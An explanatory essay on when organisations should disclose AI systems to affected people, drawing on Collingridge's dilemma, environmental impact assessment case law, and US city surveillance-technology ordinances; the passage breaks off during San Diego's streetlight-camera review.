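# When in Development an AI Deployment Should Be Disclosed to the People It Affects

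## What disclosure means, and why its timing is disputed

In AI governance, disclosure means telling people about an AI system that can affect them. A city may publish a notice that it plans to buy face-recognition cameras, a ministry may add an entry to a public list of its algorithms, and a company may release a document on the risks of a new model. Some organisations announce a proposal before anyone has written any code, while others describe a system only after it has been making decisions for months.

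Affected people are those whose benefits, work, privacy, safety or surroundings a system can change, whether or not they use it. For example, a tenant is affected when software she never sees ranks her application. A disclosure trigger is the event that makes disclosure due, such as a proposal, purchase, pilot or release, and the dispute over timing is mostly about which trigger to choose. Early disclosure comes before the decision to build, buy or use a system becomes hard to reverse. Late disclosure comes once the system is settled enough for people to judge, usually at a pilot, at release or afterwards. Early disclosure reaches people while they can still change something, but it also invites premature scrutiny, which is public judgement of an unfinished prototype that may never be used.

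### The stages of a system's life

Governments that keep lists of their AI systems sort them by stage. The British template for such records, the *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard v2.1* (2021), has six stages: idea, design, development, beta or pilot, production, and retired. The American *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026) has four: pre-deployment, pilot, operational, and retired. Pre-deployment covers both development and acquisition, so a rough sketch and a system halfway through purchase carry the same label, even though this is the period when most about a system is still undecided.

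Suppose a council wants software to rank applicants for social housing. While the software is only an idea, the council can still decide against it, hire more housing officers, or rewrite the allocation rules and leave the ranking to people. At the design stage, the council settles what will count as need, which records the software will use, who may overrule it, and whether to build or buy it. These decisions are still on paper, and changing them takes a few meetings. The next stage is a proof of concept, a short trial of whether the system can work, normally without using it to decide real cases. The council's analysts might run last year's applications through a first version and compare its ranking with the officers' decisions. They can still change the data or the model, or abandon the software, but by then people have usually stopped asking what it is for.

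A pilot is a limited trial on real cases or with real users. In the housing pilot, the software ranks actual families in one district. The council can adjust thresholds, add human checks, set up an appeal route or keep the system out of other districts, but it cannot easily give a family a flat that has already gone to someone else. After release, the contract is in force, officers have learned a new routine, and other databases depend on the ranking. Small corrections are still possible, but changing the software's purpose amounts to a new project. After retirement, the only remaining questions are whether to reopen old decisions, what to do with the data and what comes next.

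In practice, projects skip stages. A council that buys a finished product may sign the contract before it has tried anything. Signing settles most of the choices that would have stayed open until the pilot if the council had built the system itself.

### What disclosure is for

People want to know about a system for different reasons, and the reason determines how late the news can come.

Someone who wants to influence the housing software has to hear about it before lock-in, the point at which money spent, contracts signed or habits formed make a system hard to change or abandon. To influence the choice of purpose and data, they need to hear about it during the design stage, or before the contract is signed if that comes sooner. Environmental law similarly requires public participation while the options are still open.

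Disclosure meant to help people prepare can come later. An applicant who cannot redesign the ranking can still check that the council has the right income and number of children on file, or get advice. She needs to be told early enough to do this before the system's first real use. Checking a record may take a fortnight, while a worker whose job the system will alter could need a year to retrain. The first real use is the pilot, so an organisation that counts back from the release date will warn the people in the pilot too late.

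People can hold a system's makers to account after the fact, so long as the evidence still exists and the time for appeal has not run out. A description published in June does little for a family that had three weeks to contest a refusal in March. Publication can wait within those limits, but records have to be made as the work happens. If nobody wrote down at the design stage which alternatives the council rejected, no later disclosure will recover them. The British template has fields for alternatives considered and for appeals, but both are optional. American agencies must list a retired system as retired for one year, which is a short time for someone who discovers only later that it handled her case.

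A notice on the day of release therefore comes too late for people to influence the deployment and gives them little time to prepare, but it is often adequate for accountability. Some of the disagreement about timing probably arises because people want disclosure to serve different purposes.

### Collingridge's dilemma and lock-in

The standard account of why early influence is hard comes from *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) by David Collingridge, a scholar of technology policy. To avoid harm from a technology, people must see the harm coming while they can still change the technology, and Collingridge thought they seldom do. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) quotes his claim that "when change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen". Once the need is plain, change has become expensive and slow. In the housing case, perhaps nobody reading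 the design notices that points for long local residence will move families who have fled violence down the waiting list. After two years of waiting lists the effect is obvious, but by then the council has built its whole allocation process around the software.

Sunk money is one reason change becomes so hard. Another, described in *The Social Control of Technological Risks*, a UCLA Law Review article on the dilemma, is that people and institutions adjust their behaviour around a technology until some of them have an interest in keeping it. Collingridge called this entrenchment, and *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (Genus and Stirling, 2018) connects it to the economist's notion of lock-in. Collingridge's own cases were large and physical: system-built tower blocks, nuclear power, big irrigation schemes and the space shuttle. Each was slow to correct because it had long lead times,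 large units, heavy capital investment and specialised infrastructure.

Software has little of that and its code is easy to edit, but AI still faces the dilemma because code is rarely what makes a system hard to remove. A council that has let its housing officers go cannot return to ranking by hand next month, however simple the program. General-purpose AI has shown the other half of the problem too. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) points to generative AI, many of whose risks became apparent only after wide deployment. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) concludes that, where effects spread fast and set off further effects, early action on limited information might prevent harm that later, better-informed action cannot.

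Those arguments are about regulating whole technologies. When one agency is developing one system, less is unknown early on, because the people affected already know a good deal that the designers do not. A housing adviser, for example, could spot the residence problem from a one-page description. Early disclosure is partly a way to collect such knowledge, so it weakens the first half of the dilemma but does not remove it.

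According to Genus and Stirling, Collingridge proposed managing the dilemma by keeping several options open, deciding in small steps, and preferring technologies with a low "control cost", meaning the cost of applying a remedy once a decision turns out to be wrong. An agency that signs short contracts and keeps the old process running beside the new one delays its own lock-in, so it can disclose later without making the disclosure pointless. *The Science Fiction Science Method* (2025) also suggests trying to predict early on the futures a technology might bring, including how people would react to different rules.

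Genus and Stirling note that Collingridge never explained how to determine in advance who the affected parties are. This is a practical obstacle at the idea stage, because an agency that has not chosen its data or target group may not know whom to tell.

### "Upstream" engagement and the charge of speculation

In the 2000s a group of British researchers and officials tried to act on the early half of the dilemma. They called for "upstream" engagement, meaning public discussion before an innovation has become, in the words of *Open Engagement*, a paper on the biosciences, "a fait accompli". The best-known case for it is *See-through Science*, a pamphlet by Wilsdon and Willis (2004) for the think tank Demos. Britain had held a national debate on genetically modified (GM) crops, *GM Nation?*, in 2003. Critics complained that it came too late to change the direction of research, because companies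 and ministries had already made their commitments. Wilsdon and Willis argued that nanotechnology in 2004 was roughly where biotechnology had been around 1980, and that the public could still ask why anyone wanted it, who would own it and who would benefit, as well as whether it was safe. The government promised upstream debate in its ten-year science strategy.

They contrasted GM crops with human embryology, where public deliberation began early, kept pace with the science and left much less bitterness. The comparison suggests that timing matters, but the two fields differ in so many other ways that timing cannot explain the whole difference. GM crops also had an early public debate that failed. In 1994 a panel of ordinary citizens spent three days in London questioning experts on plant biotechnology, but no mechanism existed to carry the panel's conclusions into policy.

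Asking people early does nothing unless their answer can inform a decision. *Knowing when to talk* (Smith, Hartley and colleagues, 2021) describes how one funder, the Biotechnology and Biological Sciences Research Council, took this seriously. In 2015 and 2016, the council faced loud calls for public engagement on genome editing. Its staff worked through a procedure in which they first asked whether engagement could improve any decision the council had to make, and they ended up not holding a public engagement exercise.

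The more basic objection is that participants in early debate have to argue over products that do not exist and may never exist, as *Frames and comparators* observes of synthetic biology. In *If and Then*, the philosopher Nordmann (2007) criticized arguments that begin with a remote possibility ("if"), move to a consequence said to need attention now ("then"), and along the way start treating the possibility as fact. Nordmann argued that ethical concern is scarce, and that people who devote it to incredible futures have less for the technologies they already face.

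*Moving engagement "upstream"?* (Rogers-Hayden and Pidgeon, 2007), which draws on interviews with 24 people with a stake in British nanotechnology, broadly favours the upstream idea but identifies a related difficulty. When hardly anyone has heard of a technology, the way people are asked about it can shape their answers. In one official inquiry, a survey found fairly positive public opinion, while longer workshops brought out worries about control and long-term risk. The paper also warns of fatigue and anger among participants who see no link between their involvement and policy.

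Nordmann's objection applies less than it seems to an AI system that an organisation actually intends to build. He objected to speculation about immortality and mind-reading machines, but not to scrutiny of funding choices and promises that people are already making. A council's proposal to rank housing applicants has a purpose, a budget and a list of data sources. People may misjudge what the system will do, but they are discussing a concrete plan. The objection is much stronger against early notice of a general-purpose model, because even its developer cannot list its uses.

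### The case for waiting

Those who favour late disclosure argue that announcing every AI project early would alarm people about systems that will never affect them, and they have evidence that many projects are abandoned. *Enterprises need to connect AI to the right data* (Hale, 2026) reports that over half of firms have abandoned AI projects because of unclear goals. A Deloitte poll of more than 3,000 executives was reported under the headline *Only 25% of enterprise AI pilots reach production, Deloitte finds* (The News International, 2026), though the figure may describe a quarter of companies rather than a quarter of pilots. Either way, many systems are dropped even after real users have tried them, and earlier prototypes are presumably dropped more often. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions has also dropped several AI prototypes meant for the welfare system.

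An early announcement would also contain little information and soon become inaccurate. The *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard v2.1* accepts tools at the idea stage, yet its compulsory fields include the tool's performance and how often the agency uses it, neither of which exists at that stage. A team that changes its model every fortnight must either update the description each time or leave it inaccurate, and a reader who finds one false entry has reason to doubt the rest.

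Early disclosure also affects the people doing the experiments. Tait (2010), in *The governance of science*, blamed organised opposition to GM crops for bans on research trials, and complained that public engagement can sway decisions about research without anyone weighing the evidence of risk and benefit. If publicity stops a trial, nobody gets the evidence that would have settled the argument. Tait was writing about one unusually bitter controversy, and it would be a stretch to assume that a housing algorithm would meet the same reception. Still, an official who expects a hostile headline for every failed prototype will try fewer things, or will avoid calling them prototypes.

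Readers can also get through only so many disclosures. The US federal inventory for 2025 lists 3,611 AI uses across 56 agencies, up from 1,757 a year before, according to Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026). Agencies had deployed or piloted 1,818 of them. A citizens' group with two staff cannot read 3,611 entries, and the half that were neither in use nor on trial make it harder to find the ones that matter. Filtering the entries by stage would help, but only if agencies label the stages accurately.

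Finally, people can misuse some disclosed information. *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard getting ready for adoption at scale* (2024), from the British government's Responsible Technology Adoption Unit, mentions guidance on the risks that publication poses, including gaming and threats to security and intellectual property. An applicant who knows the exact weights can shape her answers to them, and a rival supplier can copy a design. Prototypes are especially exposed because their makers have not yet fixed their weaknesses. But these risks mainly affect what to publish rather than when. The council can disclose that it plans to rank applicants, and what kinds of data it will use, without publishing the weights.

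### A worked example

The figures in this example are invented. An agency starts ten AI prototypes in a year. It will pilot and then release two of them and drop the other eight, but at the design stage nobody knows which two. Each prototype has one serious fault that the staff overlook and affected people could point out. Repairing it costs £10,000 at the design stage, £30,000 after the proof of concept, £100,000 during the pilot and £500,000 after release. Telling people about one system and dealing with their replies costs £8,000 at any stage.

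| What the agency does | Cost of notices | Cost of repairs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discloses all ten at design; people find every fault | £80,000 | £100,000 | £180,000 |
| Discloses all ten at design; people find half the faults | £80,000 | £150,000 | £230,000 |
| Discloses the two at the pilot | £16,000 | £200,000 | £216,000 |
| Discloses the two at release | £16,000 | £1,000,000 | £1,016,000 |

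If people could foresee every fault, disclosing all ten would be £36,000 cheaper than waiting for the pilot, even though eight notices and eight repairs would go to waste. Collingridge denied that people have such foresight. If people working from a description catch only half the faults, the agency makes five cheap repairs, but on average one of the two survivors still has its fault in the pilot, where the repair costs £100,000. Waiting is then cheaper. If people catch a share *p* of the faults at the design stage, early disclosure costs 280 − 100*p* thousand pounds, compared with 216 thousand for waiting until the pilot, so early disclosure is cheaper when *p* exceeds 64%.

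The agency could also tell people about the two survivors between choosing them and starting the pilot. That would cost £76,000 if people find both faults and £146,000 if they find one, less than either of the other policies. The saving depends entirely on the repair costing £30,000 at that stage. If the agency had to sign a five-year contract to get its proof of concept, changing the design then might cost as much as in the pilot, and the saving would disappear.

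The sums count only the agency's money. The agency pays for notices, but the people in the pilot live with a fault until somebody repairs it, so an agency that looks only at its own budget will lean towards waiting. Besides repairs, people might want the agency to take a different two of the ten forward, and they can argue for that only if they have heard of all ten.

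## Environmental impact assessment, which must come before the decision

For more than fifty years, environmental law has tied disclosure to the decision to approve a project. An environmental impact assessment is a study of what a project would do to its surroundings, which a public authority must finish before it approves the project. The authority normally publishes a draft so that people who live near a planned mine or motorway can correct it and argue for alternatives. The authority may still approve a harmful project after considering the harm.

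The United States began the practice with the National Environmental Policy Act of 1969 (NEPA). For any major federal action that would significantly affect the environment, the responsible agency must write an environmental impact statement. The statement covers the expected effects, the alternatives, and any resources the project would irreversibly commit. An agency that is unsure whether the effects will be significant can write a shorter environmental assessment first. If it finds no significant effects, it publishes that finding and does not have to write the full statement. In the European Union, the Environmental Impact Assessment Directive requires national authorities to complete the assessment before they approve a project.

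Both laws require the assessment to come before the decision, which is easy to apply to a single permit for a single factory. But a large project involves dozens of decisions over many years, and most disputes have been about which of them the assessment must precede.

### The breeder reactor and the four factors

The classic dispute concerned a technology still in development. In the early 1970s the Atomic Energy Commission was developing the liquid metal fast breeder reactor, which turns a common, non-fissile form of uranium into plutonium and so produces more fuel than it burns. President Nixon had promised a working demonstration plant by 1980. Congress gave the programme $130 million in fiscal 1972, and the government expected to spend over $2 billion in all. The Commission accepted that it had to write an impact statement for each large plant it built, but it refused to write one for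 the whole programme, calling it too remote and speculative to assess.

A scientists' group sued, and the case reached the federal appeals court in Washington. The trial judge had put the difficulty well. Nobody needs an impact statement for E = mc², and everybody needs one well before a thousand breeder plants are running, so where in between does the duty arise? The D.C. Circuit's *Scientists' Institute for Public Information, Inc. v. Atomic Energy Commission* (1973) answered with reasoning that anticipates Collingridge's dilemma by seven years: a statement can come too early to be more than guesswork, or too late to influence the decision. To find a date in between, the court told agencies to weigh four factors:

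- how likely the technology is to become commercially feasible, and how soon;
- how much meaningful information exists about its effects and about the alternatives;
- how far the programme is making irretrievable commitments and closing off options;
- how severe the environmental effects will be if the technology succeeds.

The court then applied the four factors to the breeder, relying mostly on the Commission's own papers. On likelihood, the Commission had a detailed schedule running to 1980 and had expressed great confidence in it. On information, it had already estimated the radioactive waste from one commercial plant and the number of plants it expected by 2000, so it could work out the total. It had also prepared a cost-benefit analysis extending past 2000, which it used to persuade Congress to fund the programme but which put no figure on environmental costs. The judges did not accept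 that forecasts the Commission had used with Congress were too speculative to give the public. On commitments, federal spending exceeded $100 million a year, and the Commission admitted that this had slowed work on rival technologies. On severity, it expected some 600,000 cubic feet of high-level waste by 2000, which would be dangerous for hundreds of years. All four factors favoured requiring the statement, and the court held that it was due.

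It also set out a procedure for agencies with long research programmes. They should consider regularly, perhaps every year, whether a statement is due, and give reasons if they decide it is not.

The court's confidence about the first factor did not last. The Commission had planned for 400 breeders by 2000. By 1975, according to the Environmental Law Reporter (1975), its successor, the Energy Research and Development Administration (ERDA), would commit only to a range of zero to 80. The actual number was zero. This does not make the judgment a mistake, since people might reasonably want to discuss a programme while it is spending $2 billion that may be wasted. But it exposes a weakness in the test. The developer is best placed to judge likelihood, but it has reason to sound confident when it asks for money and doubtful when someone asks for disclosure.

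The Commission issued a draft statement in March 1974 and a proposed final one in January 1975, according to ERDA's *Final environmental statement, Liquid Metal Fast Breeder Reactor Program*. The programme remained ERDA's highest research priority.

### The duty begins with a proposal

Three years after the breeder case, the Supreme Court stopped judges from using the four factors to require an impact statement earlier. *Kleppe v. Sierra Club* (1976) was about coal mining in the Northern Great Plains, which cover parts of Wyoming, Montana and the Dakotas. Federal officials were approving mines there individually, and environmental groups wanted one statement for the whole region. The D.C. Circuit thought the officials were "contemplating" a regional plan. It applied a version of its four factors, found that the available information and the severity of the likely effects already justified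 a statement, and told the officials to report back once a study of the region was out.

The US Supreme Court reversed that decision. NEPA requires an impact statement only for a proposal, and nobody had proposed a regional plan. Without a plan, Justice Powell wrote, nobody could predict the amount of coal mining, so agencies would have nothing definite to analyse in a regional statement. He also thought a balancing test would leave agencies unsure of their duties and draw judges into their daily work. Because agencies study many things they never propose, he expected the test to produce "a good many unnecessary impact statements". People make the same argument today against announcing AI prototypes.

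Justice Marshall, dissenting on this point, noted that the government had said a regional statement would take more than three years to write. He reasoned that an agency that might propose a plan within three years should already have begun writing one. If a court has to wait for the proposal, it can only halt a finished plan and order a statement to go with it, and he argued that officials will by then write a justification of what they have decided. He thought the fear of wasted statements was exaggerated, because the test would apply only where action was likely and the danger of waiting was great. The D.C. Circuit had itself wanted officials to remain free "to dream out loud".

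Powell's rule is much easier to apply, but it lets the agency largely control when the duty to assess begins, since the agency can study, fund and negotiate for years before it produces anything it is willing to call a proposal. Marshall pointed out that the statute never defines "proposal". The Court did not overrule the breeder decision, which concerned an existing programme with a budget, but it soon rejected part of that decision's reasoning. The D.C. Circuit had treated the Commission's yearly budget requests as proposals for legislation, and the US Supreme Court held in *Andrus v. Sierra Club* (1979) that budget requests need no impact statement. An agency can still use the four factors to decide for itself when to start an assessment.

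### An assessment written after the contract

An assessment of a definite proposal can also come too late, if the agency has already promised someone the result. The Makah, a tribe in Washington State, had hunted whales for about 1,500 years but stopped in the 1920s, when commercial whaling had nearly wiped out the gray whale. In 1995, after the species had recovered, the tribe asked the federal government to help it obtain a quota of up to five whales a year from the International Whaling Commission. In March 1996 the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) signed an agreement to propose the quota and help manage the hunt. It wrote no environmental assessment until a lawyer for two campaign groups complained in June 1997. NOAA promised one in July, circulated a draft 28 days later, and renewed its agreement with the tribe on 13 October. It published the final assessment, which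 found no significant impact, on 17 October, the day before the Whaling Commission's annual meeting.

The Ninth Circuit's *Metcalf v. Daley* (2000) held that the assessment came too late. The court's earlier decisions required an agency to finish its assessment before making an "irreversible and irretrievable commitment of resources", and the judges found that the agreement of March 1996 was such a commitment. If NOAA had discovered a serious environmental problem in 1997, it might have had to break its contract. The assessment treated whether to support the tribe's whaling as an open question, although NOAA had settled it in writing more than a year earlier. The court set aside the finding of no significant impact, suspended the agreement and ordered a new assessment, but worried that the same officials might produce "first-the-verdict, then-the-trial". That worry was reasonable, since the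 government failed a second time to analyse the hunt adequately, according to The Seattle Times' *Makah whale hunts illegal* (2003).

The ruling still allows an agency to prefer an outcome, and say so, before it has assessed anything. The judges also noted that NOAA could have made its promise conditional on the result of the assessment. One sentence to that effect in the contract would presumably have kept the decision open.

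Judge Kleinfeld dissented, though he called the timing question close. He thought the government had made no irreversible commitment, because the tribe could not hunt until the Whaling Commission had granted a quota and officials had issued regulations. The assessment documents contained 200 pages of expensive expert work, and he thought it foolish to pay for them when the hunt might never be allowed. He was right that the government kept the legal power to refuse. The majority gave more weight to how two years of working with the tribe had weakened the government's willingness to refuse, which is harder to prove in court.

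### "When all options are open"

European law deals with this problem more directly. The Aarhus Convention is a treaty on public rights in environmental decisions, drawn up under the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE). It took effect in October 2001, according to UNECE's guide to the treaty, *The Aarhus Convention* (2014), and the European Commission notes that the EU and all 27 of its member states are parties. Article 6 covers permits for activities such as power stations and landfills. Its fourth paragraph requires early public participation, "when all options are open" and participation can be effective. The options include not going ahead at all, which UNECE's *Maastricht Recommendations on Promoting Effective Public Participation in Decision-making in Environmental Matters* (2015) call the "zero option".

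Members of the public can complain to the Convention's Compliance Committee. *Case Law of the Aarhus Convention Compliance Committee* (Schneider and Andrusevych, 2026) summarises several findings that depended on whether an authority could still have refused the project.

The Slovak case concerned two reactors at the Mochovce nuclear power plant. Campaigners complained in The Slovak Spectator (2010) that Slovakia was relying on a construction licence from 1986, although its regulator had approved changes to the design only in 2008. The law allowed the public to participate before the operating permit was issued, when the authority could in theory still refuse, but the Committee did not think this was enough. It reasoned that once a reactor has been built, political and commercial pressure rules out any real discussion of whether to build it or which technology to use. Participation after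 construction therefore fails the test if the authority would hardly ever refuse at that stage.

A government can close off its options by signing an agreement, without building anything. The Aarhus Convention Compliance Committee's *Findings and recommendations with regard to communication ACCC/C/2014/104* (2019) describe how this happened at Borssele, a Dutch nuclear plant that opened in 1973 with a design life of 40 years. In 2006 the government signed an agreement with the operator that allowed the plant to run until the end of 2033. The government promised not to legislate for earlier closure and to compensate the operator if it broke that promise, unless the plant failed its safety requirements. In 2012 the ministry published a draft decision to extend the design life, put the documents on display for six weeks and held an information evening in a nearby town. The consultation itself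 looks respectable, but it came six years after the agreement had settled the main question. By then the ministry could refuse the extension only on grounds of nuclear safety, and the Committee held that this did not amount to having all options open. It found that the Netherlands had failed to provide early participation, as ClientEarth's *New findings* (2019) reports.

Some projects need so many permits that a full consultation on each would be too burdensome. A residents' association in Lithuania raised this issue over a landfill at Kazokiskes, which was planned to take 6.8 million tons of waste in 20 years. It brought complaints against both Lithuania and the European Community. On the complaint against the Community, the Aarhus Convention Compliance Committee's *Report by the Compliance Committee* (2008) found no breach but set out a test. Together, the decisions on which the public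 is consulted must cover all the basic parameters of the activity and its main environmental effects. If a later permit can significantly change those parameters, the public must be consulted on that permit too.

An authority may therefore narrow the options in steps, as long as the public takes part in each step that rules options out. In the Lithuanian complaint, the public took part only after officials had ruled out options such as an incinerator and reduced the choice to two sites. An Albanian authority fixed the location of a project without the public and offered participation afterwards. The Committee held that no amount of later consultation could make up for this exclusion.

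The test leaves authorities a fair amount of discretion. Schneider and Andrusevych report that authorities may prefer one option and promote it, provided they consider the public's alternatives and give reasons for rejecting them. The Committee also accepted a Czech assessment for a nuclear plant whose exact reactor design was still undecided, on condition that the public could participate again when the authorities considered the design. An authority can therefore consult the public before it knows everything about a project, though it may have to consult again later.

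### How long assessment takes, and what it changes

Full impact statements are slow and expensive, but rare. American agencies took an average of 4.5 years, and a median of 3.5, to go from announcing a statement to making the decision, according to the White House Council on Environmental Quality's *Environmental Impact Statement Timelines (2010–2018)*. The Government Accountability Office's *Little Information Exists on NEPA Analyses* (2014) reports that the Department of Energy paid its contractors a median of $1.4 million per statement. It also gives an estimate that fewer than 1% of NEPA reviews are full statements, while about 95% are brief checks that an action belongs to a category agencies have already judged harmless.

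A four-year assessment often delays a project by less than four years, because engineering, financing and other permitting proceed at the same time. Most of the four years probably goes on studies, drafting and waiting, rather than on public consultation. The Aarhus Committee has accepted 60 working days as enough for people to study more than 6,000 pages on one project, and six weeks as enough for a waste plant. It rejected ten working days for a major landfill and called three days too short under any circumstances. Officials need further time to answer the comments, but an organisation that wanted only the public part of the process could complete it in a few months.

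It is much harder to establish whether early participation changes projects. The title of the Accountability Office's report fairly summarizes the American data. *Response on the EIA report Mochovce 3 4*, written by an opponent of that project, counted the developer's replies to public comments. By its count, 42% of submissions got no answer and only 3% led the developer to accept a new point of view, mainly on English wording. The author was hardly neutral. The comments also concerned reactors that Slovakia had licensed in 1986, so the figure may show how little people can change late in a project, but it cannot show that they would have changed more in 1985, before the licence.

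The whaling case is a small example of influence. NOAA's first agreement with the Makah did not limit where in their waters they could hunt. The second, signed after the draft assessment had gone out for comment, confined them to the open ocean, apparently to protect whales that live near the coast all year. This changed how the tribe would hunt but did not address whether it should, and the public comments may not have caused the change.

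Any count is also likely to miss some of the influence, because when officials drop a bad idea that they know they would have to defend in public, no project changes and nobody records anything. Marshall made a related point in *Kleppe*, that some of the "unnecessary" statements would be for projects that agencies abandoned because of what they learned in writing them. The case for early participation therefore rests more on what late participation has failed to do than on measured success.

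### The American changes of 2025

Two changes in 2025 loosened the American rules without changing the point at which an assessment is required. In February the Council on Environmental Quality published a rule, effective in April, withdrawing the regulations through which it had applied NEPA across the government since 1978. The regulations had required agencies to start assessments "at the earliest possible time", a phrase the Ninth Circuit relied on in the whaling case. They had also barred agencies from limiting the choice of alternatives while an assessment was under way, and had required them to publish draft statements for comment.

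Each agency now follows its own procedures, and several have made the draft statement optional. The statute still requires a statement to accompany a proposal and to list irreversible commitments, so the main argument in *Metcalf* still holds. Since Congress amended the Act in 2023, an agency must also ask for public comment on alternatives when it announces that it will write a statement, and it has two years to finish. People's only guaranteed chance to comment may therefore come near the beginning, before they have any analysis to read.

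The second change came in May 2025, when the Supreme Court decided *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*, a case about an 88-mile railway that would carry crude oil out of the Uinta Basin in Utah. The regulator had written a statement of more than 3,600 pages, but the D.C. Circuit found it inadequate because it did not fully examine the extra drilling and refining that the railway would encourage. The Supreme Court disagreed. It held that an agency need not assess the effects of separate projects, and that judges must defer substantially to the agency's choices about what to study and in how much detail.

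The ruling is about scope, but it also affects timing when one project leads to others. An agency can wait to assess the later projects until someone proposes them, by which time the railway will have been built. The Ninth Circuit took a different view in 1985, when it required the Forest Service to assess a logging road and the timber sales together because building the road would make the sales more likely. That reasoning may survive where one agency plans both projects. The breeder judgment is more vulnerable, because it treated a research programme as responsible for power stations that private companies would later build. A court today would probably leave that question to the agency.

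### The four factors applied to an ambulance service

Suppose a regional ambulance service is considering software that listens to emergency calls and suggests how urgently to respond. The service begins research with a university in January. By September it has finished a proof of concept that compares the software's suggestions for old recordings with what hospitals later found wrong with each patient. The following March, it plans to sign a five-year contract and close the desk where nurses now review doubtful calls.

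| Factor | January, research begins | September, proof of concept finished | March, contract signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood and date of use | Perhaps one in ten, years away | Better than even, within a year | Nearly certain, within weeks |
| Information available | The purpose and the data | Error rates by age, accent and type of emergency | Little more than in September |
| Options being closed off | None | Few, as the nurses are still there | Most, as the nurses are leaving |
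| Severity of effects | Deaths, if urgent calls rank too low | Deaths, now with a rough estimate | The same |

Disclosure is due in the autumn, between the second column and the third. The service then knows enough to tell people something useful, and callers' groups can still argue for keeping the nurses or for not buying the software. *Kleppe* leads to about the same date, since that is when managers would recommend a purchase. If the service waited from September to March, it would learn almost nothing more, and most of the options would be gone. Autumn may be a bad time to disclose if the supplier's discount expires in October, but *Metcalf* suggests that the service could sign on condition that it can withdraw without penalty after hearing from the public.

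The decision in January is harder. The D.C. Circuit did not weight its four factors, and did not need to, because all four supported the same conclusion about the breeder reactor. Here, severity supports telling people at once, while the other three factors support waiting. The court's less famous requirement is more useful here than the factors. Following it, the service could write down in January why it is not yet disclosing and set a date to reconsider. That would take an afternoon, and managers later tempted to postpone the review until after the contract would have their own reasons in front of them.

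### Where the analogy fails

A reactor changes little once built, so one assessment can serve for years. Environmental law also provides for changes. Borssele's licence was amended three times for new fuel between 1996 and 2013, each time with an assessment and public participation, and the plant had a safety review every ten years. A software supplier, however, may change its model every few weeks. Assessing every change would take up too much of the ambulance service's time, but if no change were assessed, the public would have been consulted about software no longer in use. The service could adapt the Committee's test for multiple permits and consult again when a change affects the basic parameters. Correcting how the software handles street names would not qualify, but letting it close calls without a human would. An update that looks minor on paper can still change a model's behaviour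 a great deal, so the service would have to test each version on the same recordings and treat a large shift in the results as a change of parameters, however the supplier described the update.

The second difference is that the people most at risk from a power station live near it, so an authority can expect to reach them with a notice in the local paper and a meeting in the nearest town. Even for power stations, local notice sometimes falls short. Czech rules required notice only in municipalities within about 13 kilometres of a nuclear plant, and the Aarhus Committee found that too narrow for something that could harm people much further away. The ambulance service cannot define such an area at all, because its software will affect people who have a stroke or a fall next year, and they do not yet know who they are. The service would have to look for people who can speak for them, such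 as patients' groups, interpreters and call handlers, and it could easily miss someone. If the software misjudges callers with a particular accent, those callers may be a minority in every town in the region.

Impact assessment also requires an official decision that it can precede. A mine needs a permit, but a company can often start using software to rank job applicants or set its workers' shifts without one, so there is no proposal for anyone to comment on and no authority obliged to listen. Some American cities have created such a decision for their own departments by requiring them to get approval before a purchase.

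## US city laws that require disclosure before surveillance technology is bought

In 2016 San Diego agreed to spend about $30 million on streetlights with traffic and parking sensors, which the city's Sustainability Department had proposed. Some 3,000 of the lights contained cameras. The police did not notice the cameras for well over a year, according to *The Flock fight was not a one-off* (2026), a newspaper history reposted by PANA, a local immigrants' group. In 2018 they began using the footage to investigate crimes, without telling the public. Residents protested when they found out, and in 2020 the mayor ordered the cameras shut off (KPBS, 2024).

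Several American cities have passed ordinances on surveillance technology. Before a city department buys or uses such technology, it must publish a report on the likely effects, much like an environmental impact statement, and get the elected council's approval.

### The laws in Seattle, Oakland and San Diego

The Seattle City Council required such approval as early as 2013, but only for surveillance equipment. Government Technology reports that when the Seattle police bought Geofeedia, a tool for searching social media, in 2016, nobody reviewed the purchase because Geofeedia was not hardware. The council then replaced the law with *The City of Seattle's acquisition and use of surveillance technologies* (2017), which also covers software.

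Oakland chose to require disclosure earlier. A draft of its law, Oakland City Council's *Surveillance & Community Safety Ordinance* (2017), required a department to notify the city's Privacy Advisory Commission before applying for a grant or inviting proposals from suppliers. The council then had to approve the technology before the department accepted grant money for it, bought it or used it, according to DeVries's staff report, *Surveillance Ordinance* (2017). The grant requirement matters because a police chief who has already won a grant can tell the council that refusing the technology would mean giving up free money.

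San Diego based its law largely on Oakland's and adopted it in August 2022. It is called the TRUST Ordinance, for Transparent and Responsible Use of Surveillance Technology. The version now in force, San Diego City Council's *Ordinance Number O-21762* (2024), has five steps for a new technology:

1. The department holds a public meeting in every council district where it will use the technology, and accepts written comments.
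2. It writes an impact report, which covers costs, risks, alternatives and other cities' experience, and a use policy, which becomes legally enforceable if the council adopts it.
3. It sends both documents to the Privacy Advisory Board, a panel of volunteers, before inviting proposals from suppliers. The board has 90 days to give its advice.
4. The council votes. It may approve only if the benefits outweigh the costs, the use policy protects civil rights, and no effective alternative would cost less and intrude less.
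5. Every February the department reports on how it used the technology, and the council can change or withdraw its approval.

The board cannot veto anything. If it objects, or runs out of time, the department can still go to the council.

### The streetlight cameras return

The streetlight cameras were the first technology to go through this process, along with automated licence plate readers, which record passing vehicles in a searchable database. In March 2023 the police proposed 500 cameras with plate readers for $3.5 million (Wray (2023), in *San Diego City Council backs the return of smart streetlights*). They held community meetings and presented the plan to the board on 27 April, according to a police memorandum (Lara (2023), in *The San Diego Police Department's Response to the Privacy Advisory Board's Questions*), and more than 100 questions followed.

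On 22 June, all six members present at the San Diego Privacy Advisory Board's meeting voted to recommend rejecting the police department's proposal to acquire smart streetlights (*Minutes of Meeting*, 2023). In its draft memorandum, *San Diego Police Department Proposal to Acquire Smart Streetlights*, the board complained that the police had left out critical information that the ordinance required. The board's later timeline, *Smart Streetlights Update* (2024), lists missing details about the vendor and weak safeguards against unauthorised access.

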